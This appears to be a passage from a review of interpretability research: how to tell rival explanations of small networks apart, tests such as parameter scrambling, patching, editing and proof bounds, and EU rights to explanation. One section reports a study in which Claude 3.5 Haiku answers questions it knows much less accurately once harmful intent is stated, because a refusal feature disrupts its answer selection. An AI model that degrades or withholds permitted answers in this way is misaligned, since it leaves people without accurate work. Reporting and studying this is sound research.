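The two networks give the same answers to all 3,481 sums, so a user can't tell them apart from the answers alone. A user who also sees the score of every candidate answer could do so by measuring distance irrelevance, which depends only on those scores. How well behaviour identifies the algorithm therefore depends partly on how much of the behaviour one records.

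Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of the attention between these two extremes and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which happened at stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms in parallel. The comparison covers only networks that arrange the numbers on circles, and just 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained did so. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

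### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result that lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

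A neuron can give a clue to the answer. On a 66-hour clock, a neuron with frequency 11 has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a coset. A 67-hour clock has no such exact cosets, because 67 is prime, but the neuron still has almost the same value for numbers that are 6 apart. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets. In their abstract algorithm, the network uses neurons with a few different frequencies that are active on approximate cosets containing the answer, and finds the answer where these sets overlap.

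They tested this on transformers with and without learned attention and on simpler networks with no attention. Before the ReLU, nearly all first-layer neurons in every type of network fitted a wave in a plus a wave in b, whereas Nanda and colleagues had modelled neurons with products of waves. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock, as the theory predicts. On the 66-hour clock, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

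McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which remains the same method whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. The Clock and the Pizza could likewise be different ways of implementing their algorithm. In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. These inputs should lie on the edge of a circle if attention had already added the angles, or fill a disc if it had only averaged the points. They filled a disc in both networks, with two dimensions explaining more than 99%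 of the variance.

These two arguments affect the count of algorithms differently. Grouping the Clock and the Pizza under one template is a choice of level of description, like treating networks A and B as one method for finding the larger number. It suits someone who wants to predict how the next network trained on this task will behave. Someone who plans to remove all but one circle still needs the finer description, because only one of the two networks then fails on pairs at certain distances. The other argument makes a factual claim, that the standard network never computes the Clock's angle sum before its neurons. If that is right, the original how-explanation was wrong about one step despite its success with ablations. The differences in the table would then need another explanation, since the two networks do respond differently to changes in their inputs.

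The choice of mathematical tool can also make an algorithm look more or less complicated than it is. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks used all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to analysing multiplication with a tool made for addition. With the right tool, only a few frequencies stand out, and they show that the network converts multiplication into addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7), so the network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5.

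### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two research teams studied the same type of small network trained on this second group and reached different conclusions.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the explanation of modular addition to other groups. A representation of a group assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when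 c is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. They could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost exactly. Removing the larger of the two representations of ab from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Networks trained from different random starting points used different representations, so they concluded that the networks use algorithms from the same family, but which one a network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

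Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They proposed that each neuron instead checks one fact about the result, such as whether item 5 ends up in place 1. In an example they give, the neuron works like this:

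| Place j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first rearrangement puts item 5 in place j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The second rearrangement moves place j to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron adds one number from each row. If the first rearrangement puts item 5 in place 2 and the second moves place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. The sum is zero exactly when the places match, so a positive sum means that item 5 is not in place 1. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. The rearrangements that put item 5 in one particular place form a coset, which gives the account its name. Twenty-five such checks, one for each item and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

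The two accounts are harder to tell apart than they sound. A 5 × 5 matrix can represent a rearrangement of five items, with a 1 in row i and column j if item j goes to place i and a 0 otherwise. Each entry is also the answer to one of the coset questions, so a network that has computed all those answers has also computed the matrix, whether or not it ever multiplied two matrices. Recovering ρ(ab) from the neurons therefore shows that the network has computed this matrix, but not which method it used.

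| Observation | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Scores correlate with the traces | predicted | compatible |
| Removing the weights that match the account ruins the network | predicted | predicted |
| Each neuron draws on a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones | predicted | partly explained |
| Neurons' inputs are nearly constant on cosets | not predicted | predicted |
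| Replacing ReLU with absolute value lowers the loss | not predicted | predicted |

The last result seemed to be especially strong evidence for the coset account. Under that account, replacing ReLU with an absolute value should help, because the absolute value keeps the negative sums that ReLU sets to zero. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

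Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the dispute in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account leaves out how ReLU units multiply matrices. Which numbers a neuron should use is missing from the coset account, and any five different numbers would cancel in the same way as those in the table.

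Their own explanation is easiest to picture for rearrangements of four items. The matrices of one representation then rotate or reflect a tetrahedron, rearranging its corners. Wu and colleagues found that a neuron's input weights correspond to how far along some fixed direction a corner lies after such a motion. This value depends only on which corner has moved to which position, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of entries from a single representation's matrices, so the same structure accounts for what both teams saw.

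It also explains why networks in the first paper learn one of the representations for five items much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The more common one needs only 5 corners and so 25 neurons, one for each pair of corners, while the other needs at least 10 corners and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each of 100 trained networks. With their own explanation, the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks. With the coset explanation, it was 0% for every network. The researchers caution that this is only weak evidence against the coset explanation, because a better calculation based on it might have given a higher guarantee. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and in many of the others they found specific ways the structure differed from their description.

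They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation did not fit, and got qualitatively similar results. The interventions could have produced evidence against the coset explanation, but the results Stander and colleagues got were only weak evidence for it.

Research on this question continues. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses the training process mathematically for any finite group and links what networks learn to the group's irreducible representations. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in all such networks. This conjecture and the 2026 result can both be true if Wu and colleagues are right.

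### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for every explanation that passes the usual tests, whereas researchers in these disputes compared two or three that had already been proposed. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

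They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

A single neuron can show why a network has so many possible interpretations. Suppose the neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, to get 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher reads both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 counts as "on", it computes AND. Either reading is acceptable as long as the labels on later neurons are consistent with it.

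The algorithm-first search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the interchange intervention test with a perfect score, in 159 different placements in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

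These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But if two neurons hold the same value, an explanation that mentions only one of them may be true, though incomplete. The circuit test is also lenient, because it runs each part with the rest of the network switched off. Many of the 85 circuits might fail under attack, as the six pieces that predicted "her" did.

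A more serious problem is that the two algorithms both passed the interchange test. Sutter and colleagues needed very complicated mappings to match an algorithm to almost any network. Here, sorting the neurons' values into "on" and "off" was enough because the networks were so small and had so few distinct inputs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. Researchers could accept that there are many explanations and judge each by whether it helps people predict or control the network, as long as they state which purpose they have in mind. Those who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron. A more promising rule, taken from causal abstraction, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's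 states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

A unique explanation may not always exist. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have the same problem as their small networks, but they think anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear.

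Evidence can fit several accounts of how a model computes a decision, just as it can fit several accounts of what the model decided. Researchers can test rival accounts of what it decided on an input where those accounts disagree. To test rival algorithms, they need an intervention for which the algorithms predict different results, which is harder to find. Both teams that studied rearrangements had all the weights, every possible input and matching ablation results, but this evidence did not settle which algorithm the networks used. Replacing ReLU with absolute value looked like the decisive experiment until Wu and colleagues tried it on a network that the coset account did not fit.

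## Tests that show which kind of explanation has been found

An experiment supports an explanation only if it would probably have turned out differently had the explanation been false. In the dispute over rearrangements, the experiment that replaced ReLU with an absolute value did not meet this standard. Researchers have five main ways to test an explanation: scrambling the parameters, intervening on activations, editing the parameters, predicting behaviour on new inputs, and proving a bound on performance. What-explanations and how-explanations lead to different predictions for each test, but researchers have not always designed their experiments to distinguish the two.

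### Scrambling the parameters

The simplest test is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and generate the explanation again. The randomized network makes different decisions for different reasons, so explanations of what the model decided and of how its parameters compute the decision should both change. An explanation that stays the same must come from the input, the architecture or the explanation method.

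This test became well known through heat maps, which people had often judged by whether they highlighted a plausible part of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the image classifier Inception v3 one block at a time, starting at the output. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Two other popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, kept producing the same maps however much of the network was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A map that only traces a bird's outline can therefore seem to explain why a network recognised the bird.

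With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, but the signs of the attributions almost immediately lost all relation to the original signs. Some of the visual resemblance is unavoidable because each attribution has xᵢ − x′ᵢ as a factor. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are.

The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on these images. Failing the test on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a method always ignores the parameters.

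Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random models. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and predicted, from its description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

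For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that replaced each token with fresh noise. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer for small models. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves or even strengthens. An autoencoder could then find easily described features even in a network that has learned nothing.

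The range of tokens a feature responds to does distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, which suggests more abstract concepts. In random models, features in later layers still mostly respond to one token or a few. So the autoencoders do capture something about the trained parameters, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

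Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In the mildest version, the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. This limit leaves room for learning, because a direction can meet it and still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned.

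Their experiment with artificial activations avoids this problem because they built the activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

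*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to many randomised networks and counts how many of the resulting explanations fit at least as well as the explanation of the real network. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by the number of random networks plus one. If none of 99 random networks produces an explanation that fits as well, the p-value is 0.01.

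Passing shows only that an explanation depends on the weights in some way, since even a printout of the weights would pass. To tell a how-explanation from a what-explanation, a researcher needs to change the parameters without changing any answers. Turning network B into network A should change the account of the steps but not the explanation "it returns the larger number". Turning B into D only rescales the unit, so it should change neither.

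### Intervening on activations

If a what-explanation correctly identifies internal content that a decision depended on, changing that content should change the decision. A how-explanation also makes predictions about the computation between that content and the decision, such as which later activations change and which other interventions should have no effect.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model got all of them right. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

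Earlier work had found attention heads that select the answer to such questions. Their query side, which reads the current token, responds to a feature for needing an answer, and their key side, which reads earlier tokens, responds to a feature for "correct answer". The researchers used these features to compare three explanations of the errors.

| Explanation of the errors | Prediction | Finding |
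|---|---|---|
| The model comes to treat the wrong answer as true | The "correct answer" feature is stronger on the wrong answer | It was stronger on the right answer in 93% of cases |
| The heads select the right answer, but a later step reverses it | The heads still attend more to the right answer | They often attended more to the wrong one |
| A refusal feature interferes with the heads | Suppressing it restores both attention and accuracy | Attention shifted back and accuracy rose to 93% |

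The feature in the last row is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which supports the claim that the feature acts through attention. Together with the attention patterns, this result is much stronger evidence than the recovery in accuracy alone, because that recovery would also fit a mechanism that reversed the answer at the end.

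"The model answered wrongly because it detected harm and began to refuse" is a what-explanation, and it passes this test well. The account of the steps is less complete. The researchers found almost no interaction between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" feature, though one might expect the first to work against the second. The refusal feature instead interacts with features that detect harmful phrases, which lowers attention by 3.4 standard deviations more than the average for random pairs of features.

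If this were the full mechanism, reducing harm detection on the right answer should help the model choose it, but it did not do so consistently. Increasing harm detection on the wrong answer did help, raising accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, suggest that harm detection may be spread over many layers and note that their features don't capture everything that interacts with refusal. The asymmetry shows that the how-explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't cast doubt on the what-explanation.

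A later experiment compared the two kinds of information more directly. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, found two features that seemed to mean "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. Their connections to later features explained the difference, because the ineffective one led to features for writing colours as computer codes. This suggested that suppressing it would change the answer if the question asked for the code for green. When the researchers tested this, the answer changed to the code for blue.

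The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with only one feature that affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. It scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activated each feature, on a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and 0.5 is the average for guessing. The score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one connects to. Ten groups is a small sample and the predictions were still poor, but the improvement is consistent with the idea that knowing how a network uses a feature adds information beyond knowing what the feature represents.

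### When a patch uses a route the network does not

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x through three units. The first and third units hold x, and the second always holds 0. The output is

0·(first unit) + 2·(second unit) + 1·(third unit) = x

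Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Before the patch, the units hold (1, 0, 1). The source run differs by 4 in the first unit and 0 in the second, so the patch adds the average, 2, to each. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 produces. Neither of the changed units affects the output in a normal run, but the patch used the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

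Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. They searched for a single direction that encodes which name came first, so that patching it would make the model give the repeated name a higher probability than the other name. They searched in a layer of neurons and in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In each case, they repeated the patch after removing the part of the direction that the next relevant weights map to zero.

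| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the neuron layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

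A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the neuron layer, most of the effect depended on the part that should have had no effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream did much better on these tests. Makelov and colleagues recommend working at such bottlenecks, which all the relevant information has to pass through, and checking more than the final output.

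Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They were answering the 2023 version of Makelov et al.'s paper, and Geiger is also an author of its 2024 conference version. They show that the proposed check would reject even the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching that unit from 5 into 1 gives 5. But part of the unit's direction cancels out in the output weights when combined with the second unit, and removing that part reduces the result to 1.8.

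Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They think reversing 4.2% of predictions amounts to a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach far higher figures, such as 85%. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact.

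The reply is right about the check and the need to test directions on new examples. But the copying network still shows that a patch can work perfectly and point to the wrong route. Setting the network's first two units to zero leaves the output at x, while setting the third to zero makes the output 0, so only the third matters in a normal run. In the longer 2023 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that explanations in terms of whole components don't always deserve priority over those in terms of directions. The dispute is partly about which parts to count, as with the rival algorithms for modular addition.

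A how-explanation is best tested with both patching and ablation. Patching shows that a change is enough to produce an answer. Ablation helps to show whether the network relies on the proposed route, and this includes the adversarial ablation that revealed problems in the six-piece account of "her".

### Editing the parameters

A how-explanation should predict where an edit to the weights will work, how large its effect will be and what else it will change. A what-explanation implies only that the model's decision will change if the edit removes the grounds for that decision.

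*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests the assumption that the weights to edit are those where a model stores a fact. It uses 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers locate each fact with causal tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns.

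They also edited each fact at various layers with ROME, a method that adds a rank-one matrix to the weights of a neuron layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best where restoring the activations had the greatest effect. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between edit success and the effect of restoring activations was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

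There was little variation to explain, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing, a setup with little practical use.

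Their explanation is that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but an edit elsewhere may override it. For example, either halving B's output weight or subtracting 1 from its final output makes it return 6 instead of 7 on (7, 5), although nothing at the output stores the comparison between a and b. On (5, 7), halving the weight leaves the answer at 7, while subtracting 1 changes it to 6. An edit's side effects are therefore better evidence than its success on the intended input.

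Makelov and colleagues propose a more specific cause. They prove that for any patch along one direction in a neuron layer, some rank-one edit to the weights gives the same output at that token. If the patch works by activating a dormant pathway, the edit does too, so it can work even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and had made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each of these heads. The same method worked much worse at 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well, so the original difference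 had come from how the earlier researchers chose the edit. When Wang and Veitch edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

Editing the right place can still have advantages. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove chosen capabilities. A stronger test requires a model in which researchers already know where the information is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such models by training them on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and allowed each group's data to change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

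They then applied three methods for removing some of the people's data from a model. To measure precision, they calculated the probability that a weight storing the unwanted data would show more signs of editing than one that didn't store it, where chance is 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, the best method scored 0.515. An idealised method that was given the right weights in advance scored 0.915. The two did almost equally well when judged only by whether the model still gave the addresses.

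The difference appeared when the researchers trained the edited models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times. Models edited with the idealised method revealed the fewest addresses, but the best ordinary method prevented leaks of phone numbers and driver's licences just as well. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store knowledge in such well-defined places.

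An edit is therefore a good test of an explanation of how parameters compute a decision only if the researcher predicts more than the edit's success. The emoticon edit was based on an account of what one piece of the model reads and writes, and its effect on emoticons matched that account. A more demanding test would also predict where the edit should fail, which other outputs it should affect and whether it should survive further training.

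### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can use either kind of explanation to predict how a model will handle inputs unlike those they have studied. With a what-explanation, they predict that the model will keep relying on the same grounds, while a how-explanation lets them calculate whether it will. For example, they can calculate that the extra unit in B changes its answers only above 100. The most informative inputs to test are those for which the two predictions differ.

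In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple artificial tasks where several rules fitted the training inputs perfectly but gave different answers on other inputs. The researchers could predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs from its attention patterns on familiar inputs alone. They could not have predicted this from the models' answers on familiar inputs, because all the rules gave the same answers there.

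When the researchers ablated the attention patterns, they found that some of the patterns suppressed the very rule that they predicted. Such a pattern is a useful sign of what the model will do, but it does not carry out the rule. A correct prediction about new inputs therefore shows that an explanation has captured something that generalises, but not that it has captured the steps the model uses to compute its decision.

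*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead uses interventions to find the variables that a model relies on when it solves a task correctly. The researchers then check whether the model uses the same variables on an unfamiliar input, and if it does, they predict that its answer will be right. They compared this method with existing ones on five tasks, including the one with Mary and John. The method still predicts only whether an answer will be correct. Predicting which wrong answer the model will give requires an account of what the model does when the usual mechanism fails.

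Sharkey and colleagues consider predicting a model's behaviour harder but more desirable than monitoring it as it happens. Progress has been limited. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), current interpretability methods still struggle to detect where a model will fail to generalise. In a fair comparison, one group of people would get a what-explanation and another an equally general how-explanation of the same model, and both would record their predictions before anyone runs the model.

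### Proving a bound on performance

Experiments always leave some inputs untested, but a proof can cover them all. The what-explanation "B returns the larger number" gives a statement to prove but no way to prove it other than trying every pair. The how-explanation gives a short proof with two cases, which together cover every pair. If a is larger, the unit holds a − b, so B returns b + (a − b) = a. Otherwise, the unit holds 0 and B returns b.

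Trained networks are rarely this exact. Suppose B's output weight is 1.12 after training instead of 1, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the output is rounded to the nearest whole number. When a is larger, the output before rounding is too high by 0.12 times the difference between the inputs. Rounding corrects this when the difference is 4 or less, because the error is at most 0.48, but not when the difference is 5 or more.

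| Proof | Cases to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst error whenever a is larger | 2 | 55% |
| Check each size of gap separately | 10 | 85% |
| Run the network on every pair | 100 | 85% |

The shortest proof guarantees a correct answer only for the 55 pairs in which a is not larger, because the error can reach 1.08 in the others. The proof with ten cases is longer but gives the true accuracy. It needs only a tenth as many checks as running every pair, because it uses the fact that the error depends only on the gap. In general, a shorter proof has to group more inputs together and assume the worst case for each group, so its guarantee tends to be lower. A better understanding of the network allows a proof to be shorter without lowering the guarantee as much.

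Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this trade-off in small transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers. Running every input quickly becomes impractical as K grows. If each number has 64 possible values, there are about 17 million inputs when K is 4 and more than 10¹⁸ when K is 10. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points, with four values of K.

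They found that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds. A proof can therefore test a how-explanation in a way that a list of successful interventions can't. If a proof is short and gives a tight bound, its explanation must have identified structure that is in the weights and accounts for most of the performance.

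The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, which are small deviations in the weights that follow no pattern the researcher can use. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst case of each one. Suppose the right answer's score should lead the next best by 5, and ten separate deviations can each reduce this lead by up to 0.6. Together they could reduce it by 6, so the proof can't guarantee that the network gives the right answer. If the deviations were independent and equally likely to increase or reduce the lead, they would typically change it by only about 2, and the network would almost always be right.

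A weak bound therefore doesn't refute an explanation, which is why Wu, Jaburi and colleagues were cautious about their 0% guarantee for the coset account. A valid proof also doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one, because the same network may allow several proofs. So far, the method works on small networks with precisely defined tasks. For a language model that writes essays, researchers would first have to define the property they want to prove.

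### What the tests can show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the parameters | An explanation ignores what the network learned | An explanation that changes describes the network's steps |
| Intervene on activations | A decision depends on some internal content, and certain rival accounts are wrong | The network normally uses the route that the intervention used, or how its weights compute the content |
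| Edit the parameters | A change in one place is enough to alter behaviour; correctly predicted side effects support an account of the steps | The network stores the behaviour in that place, or only there |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | An explanation captures something that holds beyond the cases studied | What it captures is a cause of the behaviour |
| Prove a bound | The network performs at least this well on every input covered; a short, tight proof also shows that the explanation found real structure | An explanation is wrong because its bound is weak, or is the only correct one |

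## When knowing what the model decided is enough

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation, and the dispute over what she should get reached the European Union's highest court.

### What a refused customer can demand

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that anything more was a trade secret. This information made her look very creditworthy, although the real assessment had led to the refusal. A court in Vienna consulted an expert, who said the firm should also disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula,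 her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert said, the firm should provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A firm does not meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The right exists mainly to let people contest a decision, and to do that they need to understand which of their data the firm used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

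A good what-explanation can pass the Court's test, even though the word "procedure" sounds like a demand for a how-explanation. A full list of steps fails the test. For example, the lender with two scoring models could tell a refused applicant what income would have been enough, and this would be true whichever model it used.

The explanation must still describe what was "actually applied", so a plausible story is not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the equal weighting it described, the company has to explain the difference. The customer can hardly check this herself. But a firm that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The formula can therefore still help an official check whether the simple explanation is true.

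### Whether machines should explain more than people do

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, had already argued for explanations at about this level. They support a right to an explanation, but they think many proposals would hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Her beliefs and desires explain the decision, and a complete record of her brain states would make the explanation harder to see. Judges and officials also explain their decisions by giving reasons, without describing their brain activity.

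Those reasons are often unreliable. An applicant's smart clothes may sway a loan officer who never mentions them, and a judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent. Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that people are not transparent enough to justify a stricter standard for machines. They also warn that such a standard could keep out systems that decide better than people. A committee of the UK's House of Lords, for example, proposed that some uses of neural networks might have to wait until the networks' decisions can be explained thoroughly.

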